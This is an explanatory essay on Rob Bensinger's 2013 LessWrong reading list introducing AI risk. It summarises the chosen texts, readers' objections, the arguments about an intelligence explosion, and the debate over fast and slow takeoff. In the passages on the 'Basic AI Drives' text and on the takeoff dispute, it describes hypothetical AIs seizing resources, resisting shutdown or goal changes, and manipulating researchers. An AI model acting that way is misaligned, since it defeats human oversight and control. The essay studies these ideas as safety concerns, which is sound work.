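# Rob Bensinger's "Engaging First Introductions to AI Risk" (2013)

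## What the post listed and how it chose

*Engaging First Introductions to AI Risk* is an ordered reading list of twenty short texts about the dangers of artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Rob Bensinger, a writer interested in value theory and in how philosophy relates to psychology, posted it in August 2013 on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. He chose and ordered the texts, all written by other people, and attached a question or two to each. He didn't score or review the texts, so the evidence for what he thought of them is in those choices and in his replies to readers in the comments.

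The texts argue that people may one day create artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Such an AI might improve itself, and so become better at improving itself, until it far exceeded human ability. Writers on LessWrong called this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. The texts also argue that unless its makers had managed to give the AI goals that are good for people, it would then pursue other goals very skilfully, in ways that harm people. In 2013 a very capable AI with good goals was usually called a Friendly AI, and one without them an Unfriendly AI.

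### LessWrong, the Sequences and MIRI

According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Eliezer Yudkowsky used his own posts from it to seed LessWrong in February 2009. Two months later Yudkowsky finished the Sequences, several hundred essays on reasoning and AI that he had been writing since 2006. Most of the texts on Bensinger's list come from the Sequences, so they were at least four years old when he recommended them. Yudkowsky had written them for people reading the posts in order, and a newcomer who read only one would often have missed its purpose.

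Yudkowsky had also co-founded, in July 2000, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013. MIRI's *2013 in Review* describes the institute's first twelve years as some research and much public outreach, in which it includes the Sequences. Early in 2013, MIRI also decided that it had done enough outreach and turned to technical research on Friendly AI. Bensinger's list appeared a few months after MIRI, the organisation most concerned with AI risk, had stepped back from writing for newcomers.

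Bensinger's own tie to MIRI at that point is less clear. MIRI says he joined in 2013 but doesn't give a month. The limited other evidence suggests he started after the post. In a reply to a reader, he expected to contribute mainly by improving people's general reasoning skills, so he seems not to have been working on MIRI's research problems yet. By MIRI's account, the first explanation of a research problem that he helped write for the institute came out in December 2013. MIRI described him as working part-time in an announcement of new team members, which Timelines dates to March 2014. The exact day of the post is also uncertain, but it was up by about 28 August 2013, the date of a version on his own blog that he linked to in the comments.

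### The reader he had in mind

Bensinger wrote that he was aiming at "intelligent, broadly philosophical narrative thinkers" who could evaluate an argument but lacked the background and the jargon. In the comments on *Engaging First Introductions to AI Risk*, he specified that he meant people who prefer Yudkowsky's "fleshy narratives" to the "skeletal arguments" of Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director. He thought both groups were important and gave three reasons for serving the first: he better understood how to appeal to it, its members often had no contact with programmers' culture, and Muehlhauser's popular writing was already well organized while Yudkowsky's was scattered. He believed that plenty of smart high-school students could handle the material.

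Bensinger called the format a "mix tape", after the home-made cassettes on which the order matters as much as the songs. The first half was meant to explain what AGI is, and the second how to make it safe and why that matters. He divided the list into four parts. He admitted that Part I was a bit of a grab-bag, meant to unsettle a newcomer's assumptions about intelligence and agency before Part II introduced the official definitions and arguments.

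The questions show what the pieces are about, which many of the titles don't make clear. For example, Bensinger pairs "Ghosts in the Machine" with the question of whether building an intelligence from scratch is like talking to a person. Some of the questions are open, like this one, but others assume the answer. He asks why AGIs are dangerous even when they are indifferent to people, and why one should expect a self-improving AGI to become superintelligent quickly. A reader who doubts either claim will find no question about whether it is true.

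Bensinger had four aims. Aim A was to encourage clear thinking about AGI by explaining it through clear vignettes free of anthropomorphism (picturing non-human things as people). Aim B was to show the importance of Friendly AI research using the "Five Theses", which Yudkowsky sets out in the text Bensinger chose as the list's summary. Aim C was to keep up morale, because Bensinger expected that people who came to accept the possibility of Unfriendly AI might fall into nihilism, relativism or defeatism. He meant to counter this with down-to-earth meta-ethics (the study of what moral claims mean), humanistic poetry and practical strategy. Aim D was to show sophisticated newcomers what LessWrong was for and draw them further into the site.

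Only aims A and B concern AI itself. Aim C explains why the last five texts are mostly about morality and what makes a future worth having. Aim D is recruitment. When a reader asked for a section on how to help, Bensinger ranked four things non-specialists could do: give money to MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford; spread informed worry about AI risk; improve their own and other people's reasoning; and learn mathematics that Friendly AI researchers might need in later decades. He added that if the reading list worked, the second task would be simple, since people could begin by sharing the list.

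Bensinger also wrote the post for LessWrong's regulars. He asked them what they would add, remove or change, how well the list flowed, and where it left gaps too large for a newcomer. He hoped, too, to remind them of good posts he thought they had neglected. The LessWrong version was in effect a draft for comment. The version on his blog had a little more explanation and left out the discussion of method.

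### The list

| No. | Text | Author | Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power of Intelligence | Yudkowsky | I. Building intelligence |
| 2 | Ghosts in the Machine | Yudkowsky | I |
| 3 | Artificial Addition | Yudkowsky | I |
| 4 | Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers | Yudkowsky | I |
| 5 | The Blue-Minimizing Robot | Scott Alexander (as Yvain) | I |
| 6 | Optimization and the Singularity | Yudkowsky | II. Intelligence explosion |
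| 7 | Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization | Yudkowsky | II |
| 8 | The Design Space of Minds-In-General | Yudkowsky | II |
| 9 | Plenty of Room Above Us | Muehlhauser | II |
| 10 | The True Prisoner's Dilemma | Yudkowsky | III. AI risk |
| 11 | Basic AI Drives | Wiki page, several hands | III |
| 12 | Anthropomorphic Optimism | Yudkowsky | III |
| 13 | The Hidden Complexity of Wishes | Yudkowsky | III |
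| 14 | Magical Categories | Yudkowsky | III |
| 15 | The AI Problem, with Solutions | Muehlhauser | III |
| 16 | Could Anything Be Right? | Yudkowsky | IV. Ends |
| 17 | Morality as Fixed Computation | Yudkowsky | IV |
| 18 | Serious Stories | Yudkowsky | IV |
| 19 | Value is Fragile | Yudkowsky | IV |
| 20 | The Gift We Give To Tomorrow | Yudkowsky, in a version by Bensinger | IV |
| – | Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications | Yudkowsky | Summary |
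| – | Three Worlds Collide | Yudkowsky | Further reading |
| – | So You Want to Save the World | Muehlhauser | Further reading |
| – | Intelligence Explosion FAQ | Muehlhauser | Further reading |
| – | The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis | David Chalmers | Further reading |

Bensinger selected the entries and also edited one of them, number 20. He wanted a powerful ending, so he blended Yudkowsky's original with an adaptation Raymond Arnold had made for a book of solstice rituals, and put the result on the LessWrong wiki for others to improve.

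Yudkowsky wrote sixteen of the twenty texts and Muehlhauser two. Scott Alexander, a blogger who then used the name Yvain on LessWrong, wrote one, and one is a wiki page. With the summary and further reading included, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, both on MIRI's staff, account for 22 of 25 texts. The only author from outside the MIRI and LessWrong circle is Chalmers, an academic philosopher, whose paper comes at the very end, among the optional items.

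The list includes no critics, though published criticism was easy to find. Hanson had debated the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky in November and December 2008, in blog posts that MIRI was about to reissue as an e-book. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had explained on LessWrong why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Singularity Institute. Bensinger was open about wanting to persuade, and a short introduction to any subject leaves out most of the disputes. Still, a newcomer who read all twenty texts would have read the case for worry without learning that informed people had argued against parts of it.

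### How Bensinger judged a text

In *Engaging First Introductions to AI Risk*, Bensinger says he picked texts for "persuasive and pedagogical punchiness" and for how well they followed one another. They also had to be short, and he put anything longer or less essential in the further reading. Readers suggested texts in the comments, and his replies show that he also judged texts by how much they took for granted, a requirement he had not spelled out.

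One reader wanted newcomers to start with "That Alien Message", Yudkowsky's parable about a boxed-in AI with the thinking power of an entire planet. Bensinger thought it was one of Yudkowsky's most demanding pieces without equations. It corrects some specific, sophisticated mistakes about AI, and readers need to have made those mistakes, or at least hold the expectations behind them, to understand its moral. He was not sure that even someone who had finished all twenty texts would be ready for it. He made an exception for readers who had volunteered exactly the doubt it addresses, for instance that nothing could get much smarter than a human. Bensinger therefore thought a text's effect depended on what the reader already believed, which is a good reason to care about order.

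"Lost Purposes", another Yudkowsky essay, is about people who keep pursuing a sub-goal after forgetting what it was for. The reader who proposed it found it a little shallow but compelling. Bensinger said it was one of the pieces he had come closest to adding, since he felt the list needed more poetry and rhetoric "to seal the deal". He left it out because it was too long for a text whose relevance to AI is not obvious.

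A third suggestion was *Friendship Is Optimal*, a novel by a writer known as Iceman in which an AI gives people a future modelled on the cartoon *My Little Pony*. Bensinger wanted a future that readers would find inspiring and fun, and he suspected that people who weren't fans of the cartoon would miss most of the appeal. The reader disagreed, saying that Iceman seemed to have written for a general audience and that the future's pleasures were closer to those of *The Sims* or *World of Warcraft*. Bensinger was guessing at other people's taste, and both he and the reader had only impressions to go on.

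The harshest verdict fell on a text that Bensinger had included. Muehlhauser turned up in the comments to call his own "So You Want to Save the World", the list's guide to open problems in Friendly AI, "embarrassingly inadequate", if still better than nothing. He had meant it for people who already grasped the problem and would forgive its faults. Newcomers, he feared, might be put off the whole subject by discovering that so weak an article was more or less the only survey there was. Asked for particulars, he supplied five:

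- The tone is too informal and cheeky.
- It waves towards the problems with a few loosely relevant citations and never describes them in detail.
- It does not direct attention to the most important problems.
- Some of the most important ones it does not explain at all.
- It is terrible for the purposes Bensinger had in mind.

He recommended *Our Final Invention*, a forthcoming book that he compared to a detective novel. He also mentioned his own *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, which MIRI had published that February, but warned that he would now write it quite differently.

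The purposes Muehlhauser had in mind were four goals that Bensinger had just set for any text on open problems, which were to impress, intimidate, ground and intrigue readers. To impress them, the text should make clear that real mathematicians were working on Friendly AI. Bensinger doubted that pages of frightening equations would help, but he favoured formal jargon because a name like "Fun Theory" made the field sound less legitimate than it was. The text should also intimidate armchair philosophers enough to shake their confidence that they could dismiss the Five Theses without long thought and some research. He had built the list for people who like to work everything out for themselves, and he thought their typical failings were impatience, imprecision and egomania. To ground readers, the text should give them a model of practical work on the problem, partly to offset the "airy and theoretical"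 tendencies that he thought Yudkowsky's writing could encourage. To intrigue them, it should offer a couple of the easier problems to draw them in.

These goals are franker than the four aims at the head of the post and somewhat at odds with them. A reading list can impress and intimidate readers without the real content needed to ground and intrigue them. A reader might come away convinced that serious people do serious work on Friendly AI and be unable to state one problem they work on. Using jargon to show seriousness is also a little strange when the audience was chosen partly for not knowing it. Bensinger argued that his readers would benefit from seeing what patience and precision look like, which is fair, although they would need to be able to follow the precise parts.

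Later in 2013, Bensinger helped write the kind of text he had found missing, though for more expert readers. MIRI explains that a paper on one open problem had taken about two months of its researchers' time, so it tried a quicker method. Yudkowsky posted his unpolished thoughts on a problem in a Facebook group, and Bensinger and several others turned them into clearer posts for LessWrong. The first, "Building Phenomenological Bridges", dealt with how a reasoning system could treat itself as part of the physical world it is trying to predict.

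### What he could not find

*Engaging First Introductions to AI Risk* ends with twelve sets of questions, including one on open problems, for which Bensinger wanted better short texts. He wrote that he had seen most of the questions answered, but "awkwardly, abstractly, or in the context of much longer texts". The sets fall into four groups.

Three of the twelve concern the speed of the change. Bensinger wanted a short explanation of why to expect a hard takeoff (a rise from roughly human level to superintelligence in days or months), and why safety work could not wait until AGI was clearly on its way. He asked why self-improvement should be such an important threshold, and whether intelligence far above the human level would need enormous hardware from the start. He also wanted a plausible account of how an intelligence explosion would begin.

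Four more are about an AI's goals: what a preference is and why an AI's preferences should stay stable over time; why an AGI would be "hungry" for unlimited resources; why it is hard to give it predictable goals; and what makes human value complex and fragile. For the question about predictable goals, Bensinger hoped for something fairly technical, a popular treatment of the trouble with evolutionary algorithms or of Löb's theorem. Löb's theorem is a result in mathematical logic that restricts what a formal system can prove about its own reliability, which makes it hard for a self-modifying AI to prove that its next version is safe. The reader who had raised the subject replied that very few good treatments for laypeople existed.

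Two concern the state of the field. One covers whether enough people were working on Friendly AI or whether AI researchers were too dismissive of safety, and the other covers the biggest open problems. The last three concern values and stakes. Bensinger wanted an appealing picture of a future among the stars, an explanation of how the Prisoner's Dilemma (a puzzle about cooperation between two self-interested parties) relates to Friendly AI, and a conversation about ethics between a human and Clippy, LessWrong's nickname for an AI that cares only about paperclips.

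The list already had texts on several of these gaps. "Plenty of Room Above Us" was included to explain a fast rise to superintelligence, "Basic AI Drives" to explain why an AI would seek resources, "The AI Problem, with Solutions" to explain why predictable goals are hard, and "Value is Fragile" to explain the fragility of value. Bensinger still asked for something better on each point. His requests suggest that he thought the list was weakest, as teaching material, on the points that matter most to the argument for AI risk and that a sceptic would challenge hardest.

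When Bensinger asked for an opening scenario, a reader objected that nobody knew enough to say with any certainty how an intelligence explosion would start. Bensinger agreed but still wanted what he called the standard story, in which a superintelligence works out how proteins fold, orders some by e-mail from laboratories and uses them to build advanced nanotechnology. He explained that people told this story more to make the danger concrete than because they were sure of it, and he hoped that a good telling would replace the scenario in readers' heads with "something fast and brutal". Using an example this way is legitimate so long as readers know it is an example, and Bensinger did at least ask for a brief defence of the story along with it.

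Another reader suggested a thirteenth question, about when to expect AGI. Some people this reader had talked to thought it impossible within the century. Bensinger agreed that the question belonged on the list. He said he had avoided it because a proper answer takes time and technical detail, so he had tried to make the problem feel immediate indirectly. He knew of no good way to overcome the feeling that the danger is remote, apart from a long paper on cognitive biases or a lot of hard science fiction. He considered it a solid, mainstream position that AGI this century wouldn't be very surprising, but that it would be very surprising if AGI didn't arrive within 300 years. He proposed two or three paragraphs on timing inside a three-page article on urgency, with Muehlhauser's "When Will AI Be Created?" as further reading. None of the twenty texts he had posted addressed the question.

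## The first nine texts: what intelligence is and how fast it might grow

The first nine texts lead up to the claim that an AI able to improve itself would quickly surpass human ability. Bensinger saves that claim for the ninth text and uses the first five to address misconceptions he expected newcomers to have. None of the twenty texts estimates when AGI will arrive.

### Wrong pictures of intelligence

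In *The Power of Intelligence*, the MIRI essay that opens the list, Yudkowsky argues that intelligence is more than the book learning many people associate with the word. He describes early humans as "Squishy Things" without claws, armour or venom. Their descendants forged steel, edited DNA and set off nuclear explosions with much the same brains, which nobody watching early humans on the savanna would have expected. He answers people who say that intelligence is no match for a gun, or who ask where an AI would get money, by pointing out that humans used their intelligence to invent both.

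Human history is good evidence that intelligence matters more than claws, but weaker evidence about what one clever machine could do by itself. No early human could have built a bomb alone. Building one took thousands of generations of people who had hands and passed on their skills.

*Ghosts in the Machine* argues that an AI contains no inner person who reads its program and decides whether to obey it. Yudkowsky is responding to one of the most common reactions he met to Friendly AI, that an AI able to change its own code will simply delete any constraints its makers put in. In his words, "The program is the AI", so any tendency to delete a constraint would also have to come from the program. He compares this mistake to those of beginning programmers. One student's program printed a total before calculating it, and the student thought the computer should have put the steps in the right order,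 since the right answer was logical.

An AI won't rebel out of a natural love of freedom, nor will it do the obvious or decent thing unless something in its construction leads it to. In Yudkowsky's chess example, one can't get a chess program by buying a fast processor and typing "Make whatever chess moves you think are best." Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, played better than its programmers, but every move followed from the code they had written.

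He added that builders would have to understand chess-playing thought and construct it from scratch, a claim that has held up poorly. Developers of today's language models don't write out how to understand a request. They train a neural network on huge amounts of text, and users can type instructions in plain English. The causal claim still holds, because the ability comes from the training, but the developers did not need to understand how it works.

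*Artificial Addition* describes a similar problem. Yudkowsky imagines a world where people add up sheep by instinct and have no idea how they do it. Their calculators hold giant tables of sums that experts typed in, and "two hundred plus two hundred" produces an error message. Philosophers argue that machines only simulate addition. The best experts think it will take at least a century before a calculator can add as well as a twelve-year-old. Everyone has a plan, but nobody tries to find out what addition is. They propose to enter more facts, let the machine learn from apples as children do, let it read the Web, copy evolution, wait for computers as powerful as brains, or train a neural network whose makers will never understand how it adds.

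For this text, Bensinger asks what we can conclude about the nature of intelligence from our failure to understand it. According to the parable, we can conclude very little, since addition was simple all along and seemed mysterious only because people didn't understand it. Yudkowsky also argued that clever ways of getting round one's own ignorance don't work, writing, "Until you know your idea will work, it won't." His example from AI research was reasoning about a burglar alarm, which suggests a burglar until you hear that there was a small earthquake nearby. Researchers had invented dozens of awkward logics to capture this kind of reasoning before probabilistic networks, the subject of a book by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, handled it in one scheme.

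That was wrong as a forecast about AI. Ten years after Bensinger's post of 19 August 2013, another LessWrong post, *The world where LLMs are possible*, reconsidered the mocked proposals in light of large language models. Two of them, reading the Web and training networks that nobody understands, roughly describe how developers made those models. One commenter on the parable had seen this possibility, pointing out that shooting at random is more likely to hit a distant target than not shooting at all. Another answered that AGI is a William Tell target, where a near miss could be very unfortunate. That comparison is now the better reason to give newcomers the parable, because companies can build capable systems without understanding them, and the question of whether those systems are safe remains.

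Evolution produced minds without understanding anything. In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, Yudkowsky explains why evolved creatures do not share its "goal". Calories were once scarce, so ancestors who liked sugar and fat left more children. People inherited the taste buds but not the aim of spreading their genes, so they now eat ice cream even where food is plentiful and overeating harms them. Anyone who had that aim would never eat a cookie unless they were starving. He likewise points out that a designer intends a screwdriver to turn screws, but nothing in its atoms records that purpose, and it won't reshape itself to fit a different screw. A process that selects for one thing can evidently produce a creature that wants another, though the essay doesn't spell out what this means for AI.

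Scott Alexander goes further in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, which describes a robot that has no goals. It moves forward, sweeps its camera around and fires a laser at anything that registers as blue. An observer would say its goal is to rid the world of blue objects. But it shoots at a hologram of a blue object and ignores the projector. If someone puts a colour-inverting lens over its camera, it doesn't resist or correct for the lens, and starts shooting at yellow things. Alexander then supposes that the robot has human-level intelligence in a side module with no access to its code. The module can learn exactly what a hologram is, but the laser will still fire at holograms of blue objects. The goal of destroying blue things was the builder's, and Alexander concludes that the robot itself is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer".

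This text fits poorly with the later ones. Most of the danger in Part III comes from AIs that plan, gather resources and resist interference because doing so serves their goals. Alexander's robot does none of that, although part of it is as intelligent as a person, so one can't infer that an AI pursues goals from its intelligence alone. Wei Dai, commenting on Alexander's post, imagined a robot that behaves the same way for a different reason. It models the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that a blue cell will change colour if shot, and prefers worlds with fewer blue cells. This second robot chooses its actions for their consequences, so one can't infer that an AI pursues goals just from watching it for a while either.

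In the comments on *Engaging First Introductions to AI Risk*, Bensinger compared an AGI with no appetite for resources to Alexander's robot. He pictured it stuck in a loop of picking up a hammer and putting it down, too feeble to affect anything on an interstellar scale. He asked whether the other commenter thought such AGIs were likely, but gave no argument that they weren't. Another reader worried that newcomers would not see why the essays on taste buds and the robot were included. The essays' point becomes useful only in Part III, and by then people might have forgotten them.

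### Optimisation in bits

Part II opens with *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, which Bensinger listed under its earlier title, "Optimization and the Singularity". Yudkowsky uses "optimisation" to mean steering events towards outcomes that rank high by some standard. If you jumbled the parts of a car at random, you would almost never get anything that travels, let alone anything as good as the car. The car is a tiny target in a vast space of arrangements, and its designers' power is their ability to hit it. Natural selection also hits tiny targets, where the standard is efficient replication, so an optimiser doesn't need a mind.

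Yudkowsky gave the idea a number in *Measuring Optimization Power*, an essay that is not on the list. One needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way of counting them. The formula, for equally likely outcomes, is:

optimisation power in bits = log2(all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

Suppose there are 1,024 outcomes and the process achieves the fourth best. Four outcomes are at least that good, 1,024 ÷ 4 is 256, and 256 is 2 to the power of 8, so the optimisation power is 8 bits. The best outcome would score 10 bits. Each extra bit halves the target, which is the set of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives a smaller example, in which the second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits. Yudkowsky used logarithms because real targets are so small. You would need far more than a trillion random reorderings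 of a book's letters to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

The result depends heavily on the ranking. Any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses has one chance in 2^30, so you could credit some mind with 30 bits by supposing it wanted exactly the sequence that came up. Yudkowsky rules this out with two conditions. Supposing that a mind has a certain goal must make events easier to predict, by enough to justify the added complexity, and there must be no better description that doesn't involve goals. A coin that always lands heads therefore doesn't count as an optimiser. Neither does Alexander's robot, because you can predict its behaviour better from its short program than from any goal.

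Yudkowsky also held that a highly optimised outcome is strong evidence of an optimiser. One commenter pointed out that although a 10-bit result comes up by chance only once in 1,024 tries, it is evidence against an optimiser if any optimiser would have managed at least 100 bits. Another complained that the measure ignores how many attempts the process made.

Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence, which he posted the next day, on 28 October 2008, and which Bensinger chose as the seventh text, does take effort into account. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, intelligence is optimisation power divided by the resources needed, or by the amount of optimisation that had already gone into the system. The optimisation must also work across many domains. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither could work out how to do the other's job, whereas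 people can design both. Bensinger left out the essay with the formula for optimisation power, so the list gives newcomers only a loose description of the quantity being divided.

Hanson objected in the comments that output on any task depends on several kinds of input, and that dividing by "resources" made little sense. Another commenter imagined a supercomputer that thinks at a third-grade level and a phone that thinks at a second-grade level with a thousandth of the resources. The phone would have the higher ratio, but most people would call the supercomputer more intelligent. Raw power also matters more than efficiency for the argument about danger, because an AI that could hit very small targets in many domains might do great harm however much electricity it wasted.

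### Possible minds and the intelligence explosion

This definition doesn't refer to brains or feelings. That leads to Bensinger's question for "The Design Space of Minds-In-General", an essay Yudkowsky posted in June 2008: what else is universally true of intelligences? Yudkowsky answers that we should expect very little. All human minds share a design that evolution produced once, and they occupy a small corner of the space of possible minds. We can therefore infer little about what an AI would want from what people are like.

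It may also tell us little about how capable an AI could be. The encyclopaedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* quotes a remark that people tend to put the "village idiot" and "Einstein" at opposite ends of the intelligence scale, when they are "nearly indistinguishable points on the scale of minds-in-general". If so, an AI could seem to leap from stupid to brilliant after a fairly modest gain in intelligence.

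The ninth text, Muehlhauser's "Plenty of Room Above Us", argues that the rise would continue, and quickly. The argument depends on four premises: that intelligence far above the human level is possible, that an AI could redesign its own thinking, that each improvement would help it find more, and that this would take little time.

There is good reason to think that much greater intelligence than ours is possible. Evolution works without foresight, and it would be a strange coincidence if the first species able to build a technological civilisation were also about as intelligent as anything can be. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter on his website, Muehlhauser adds that a programmer can make innovations in a day that evolution could not have found in billions of years.

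*Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* argues that an AI could redesign its own thinking. Yudkowsky distinguishes a process that improves things from the things it improves. Natural selection produced cats, but cats do not redesign natural selection. Scientists build on earlier discoveries, but their brains have the same parts as those of the first farmers. He calls the part that stays fixed the "protected" level. Occasionally an invention has changed this level a little, as sexual reproduction did for evolution and as writing and science did for human thought, and each time improvement sped up. An AI that could rewrite its own code would have no protected level doing the optimising. Yudkowsky accepts that a weak AI would gain nothing from this freedom, just as a chimpanzee would gain nothing from being free to redesign its brain.

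Whether improvements would keep leading to more improvements is much less certain. People often asked Yudkowsky what would happen if each equal step up in intelligence took exponentially more rewriting. He replied that natural selection had put roughly constant pressure on the human line, and that equal steps had not seemed to take exponentially longer. This shows that steady outside pressure kept working up to the human level, but not how much an AI would gain from its own efforts beyond that level, after making the easy improvements.

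Whether an AI's self-improvement stalls or explodes depends on the size of each gain relative to the last. Suppose its first rewrite adds 10 points to its ability. If each gain makes possible another half as large, the next ones are 5 and 2.5, and the total never exceeds 20. If each is instead 1.2 times as large as the last, the next ones are 12 and 14.4, and the total grows without limit. We can't tell from the history of evolution which to expect.

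Yudkowsky called his case "mere analogic reasoning" and said the analogies were good at best for qualitative predictions. In a later paper for MIRI, he wrote that the key issue was the returns from reinvesting intelligence in more intelligence, and that there had been very little attempt to treat the intelligence explosion formally. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) prints a reply by Hanson directly after the earlier essay.

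Gains that grow without limit could still come slowly. A round of improvement might take minutes if it only required editing code, or months if it required new chips or slow experiments. Yudkowsky points out that an AI would think "at transistor speeds", but that would remove only some of these delays.

### The dispute over fast takeoff

One reader of Bensinger's post thought that newcomers shouldn't have to accept the idea of a fast takeoff. The reader argued that even if people could switch off an AI that improved slowly, they might not realise that they needed to. An AI several dozen times smarter than a human could probably get through corporate red tape or manipulate a team of researchers. The reader also noticed that the list jumps from Alexander's robot, the only machine they could find before the texts on risk, to AIs with the powers of genies.

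The reader put the argument in symbols. P1 is the probability that people build a strong AGI, P2 the probability that it takes off fast, and P3 the probability that any strong AGI is destructive. A newcomer has to understand more to grasp P1 × P2 × P3 than to grasp P1 × P3, even if P2 is close to 1. If P1 is 0.8 and the other two are 0.5, the version with a fast takeoff requires people to accept three claims and yields a 20% risk of disaster. Leaving out the fast takeoff reduces the claims to two and raises the calculated risk to 40%.

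This works only if P3 is the same whether or not the takeoff is fast. In general, the total risk is:

P1 × [P2 × P3(fast) + (1 − P2) × P3(slow)]

If P1 stays at 0.8 and P2 at 0.5, but a fast takeoff is destructive with probability 0.9 and a slow one with probability 0.1, the total is still 0.8 × (0.45 + 0.05), or 40%. Fast takeoffs now account for 36 of those 40 percentage points. For a newcomer who believed that takeoff would certainly be slow, the risk would be 8%. On these numbers, leaving out the question of speed would omit most of the reason for worry.

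Bensinger had replied before the reader produced the formula. He said that even if fast and slow takeoffs were equally likely, he would want most of the effort spent worrying about fast ones. He also thought fast ones were significantly more likely, but he didn't explain either judgement. He seems to have considered a fast takeoff more dangerous, and if so, he would have rejected the assumption of a single P3.

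The reader answered that introducing a subject is different from setting priorities. An introduction needs only the simplest risk that gets people's attention, and fast takeoff can come later, when it will make a stronger impression. People who hear only about fast takeoff might also conclude that AI is safe as long as nobody lets it improve itself very far. This is good teaching advice if slow takeoffs are dangerous enough to worry about on their own. The reader's examples of red tape and manipulation make that plausible, but the list includes no argument for it.

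They also disagreed about protein folding. The reader guessed that an AI only several dozen times smarter than humans probably wouldn't solve it, and Bensinger asked, "Ever? For how long?" Bensinger was right to be sceptical, though neither of them foresaw how it would happen. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised program with no general intelligence, largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's structure, before anyone had built the very advanced AGI that the reader had associated with that ability.

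AI now does a growing share of AI research, but within companies where people are in charge, rather than as a lone program rewriting its own code. Research won't necessarily speed up in proportion. If improving an AI also depends on slow experiments or on open-ended judgement about what to try next, either could limit the feedback loop that Yudkowsky described.

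## The last eleven texts: why an AI's goals could go wrong

For the second half of the list, Bensinger takes it for granted that people might build an AI far more capable than themselves, and turns to what it would want. The six texts of Part III make the case for danger. No single one of them contains the whole argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A very capable mind can have almost any goal.
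2. Almost any goal gives an AI reason to gain resources and resist interference.
3. Human values are complex, so they have no short description, and fragile, so leaving out one part could ruin the result.
4. A superintelligence whose makers set its goals carelessly would therefore be a disaster for people.

Someone who rejects the first premise can hope that a brilliant AI would work out for itself that it ought to be kind. If the second is false, an AI with a silly goal might pursue it without interfering with people. And if human values were simple, the AI's makers could write them down.

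### Minds with other goals

Part III opens with *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, which Yudkowsky posted in September 2008. In the usual version of the puzzle, two criminals each face a year in prison. Each can stay silent (cooperate) or testify against the other (defect), which takes a year off their own sentence and adds two to the other's. Each does better by testifying, whatever the other does, but if both testify, they serve two years each instead of one. Yudkowsky complained that the story works only if you pretend to be completely selfish. Most people wouldn't be happy to walk free while their partner served three years.

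He wanted a case in which people would defect with a clear conscience. Four billion people have a fatal disease. The cure requires a substance that humans can produce only by working with a paperclip maximiser, a being from another dimension that cares only about the number of paperclips in its own universe. Each side has one chance to seize extra substance for itself, but doing so destroys some of the total. The two sides have never met and will not meet again.

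| | Maximiser cooperates | Maximiser defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humans defect | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Bensinger's question for this text is "What kind of jerk would Defect even knowing the other side Cooperated?" Most readers will find that they would, since letting a billion people die for two paperclips seems monstrous. The maximiser is in the same position, because it cares as little about human deaths as people care about paperclips. It feels no pleasure, pain or malice. One commenter compared this to the Spanish conquest of Mesoamerica, where some inhabitants supposedly asked whether the Spaniards ate gold, because they couldn't see why else anyone would kill for it.

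A newcomer could easily miss the relevance to AI, because Yudkowsky was making a point about how to teach game theory. Hanson commented that he would still start an introductory course with the ordinary version, which Bensinger's list doesn't include.

In the story, Yudkowsky also assumes the first premise. He stipulates a capable being that wants only paperclips, without arguing that one could exist. His earlier point that evolution produced people who don't share its "goal" supports the premise better. It makes it plausible that minds with very strange goals could exist, but it doesn't show which goals AI developers are likely to produce.

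### Resources and interference

The eleventh text is a wiki page, "Basic AI Drives", on an idea that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out in 2008. An AI that wants to make paperclips needs matter and energy. It also has reason to stop people from switching it off or giving it a new goal, since it would then make fewer paperclips. The reasoning hardly changes if the goal is to cure cancer or prove theorems. Nobody has to program the AI to want power or fear death. Bensinger asks why AGIs are dangerous even when they are indifferent to people. The answer is that people own things the AI could use, and they might try to stop it.

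The reasoning doesn't hold for every goal. A commenter on *Engaging First Introductions to AI Risk* pointed out that an AI would seek more resources only if they were worth more to it than what it gave up to get them, given how heavily it discounted the future. The commenter thought even a fairly stupid AI could meet this condition, and imagined one paving the solar system with inefficient transistors to find a short answer to Fermat's Last Theorem.

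Ben Garfinkel, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, objected to predicting what an AI will want from what most possible goals have in common. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020), an interview by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, he said that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open. With 100 windows, only one of the 2^100 combinations has them all closed, but it would be silly to predict that manufacturers will leave some open. Similarly, most possible preferences about the objects in a room would involve tearing them apart, because there are far more ways for things to be in pieces than intact, but hardly anybody wants to do that. He argued that you also have to ask whether the process that produces a technology favours harmless designs.

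He is right that we learn little just from counting possible goals. But aeroplane makers know what a closed window looks like and can check every one before take-off. AI developers can make a similar check only if they can specify good goals and tell whether an AI has them, so the argument depends heavily on the third premise.

### Wishes and smiles

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky tries to show how much a simple request leaves out. He imagines an Outcome Pump, a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. Its user can also make outcomes more or less likely by setting the chance of a reset for each one. If a reset has a 99% chance when a coin lands heads and a 1% chance when it lands tails, the odds of tails rise from 1:1 to 99:1.

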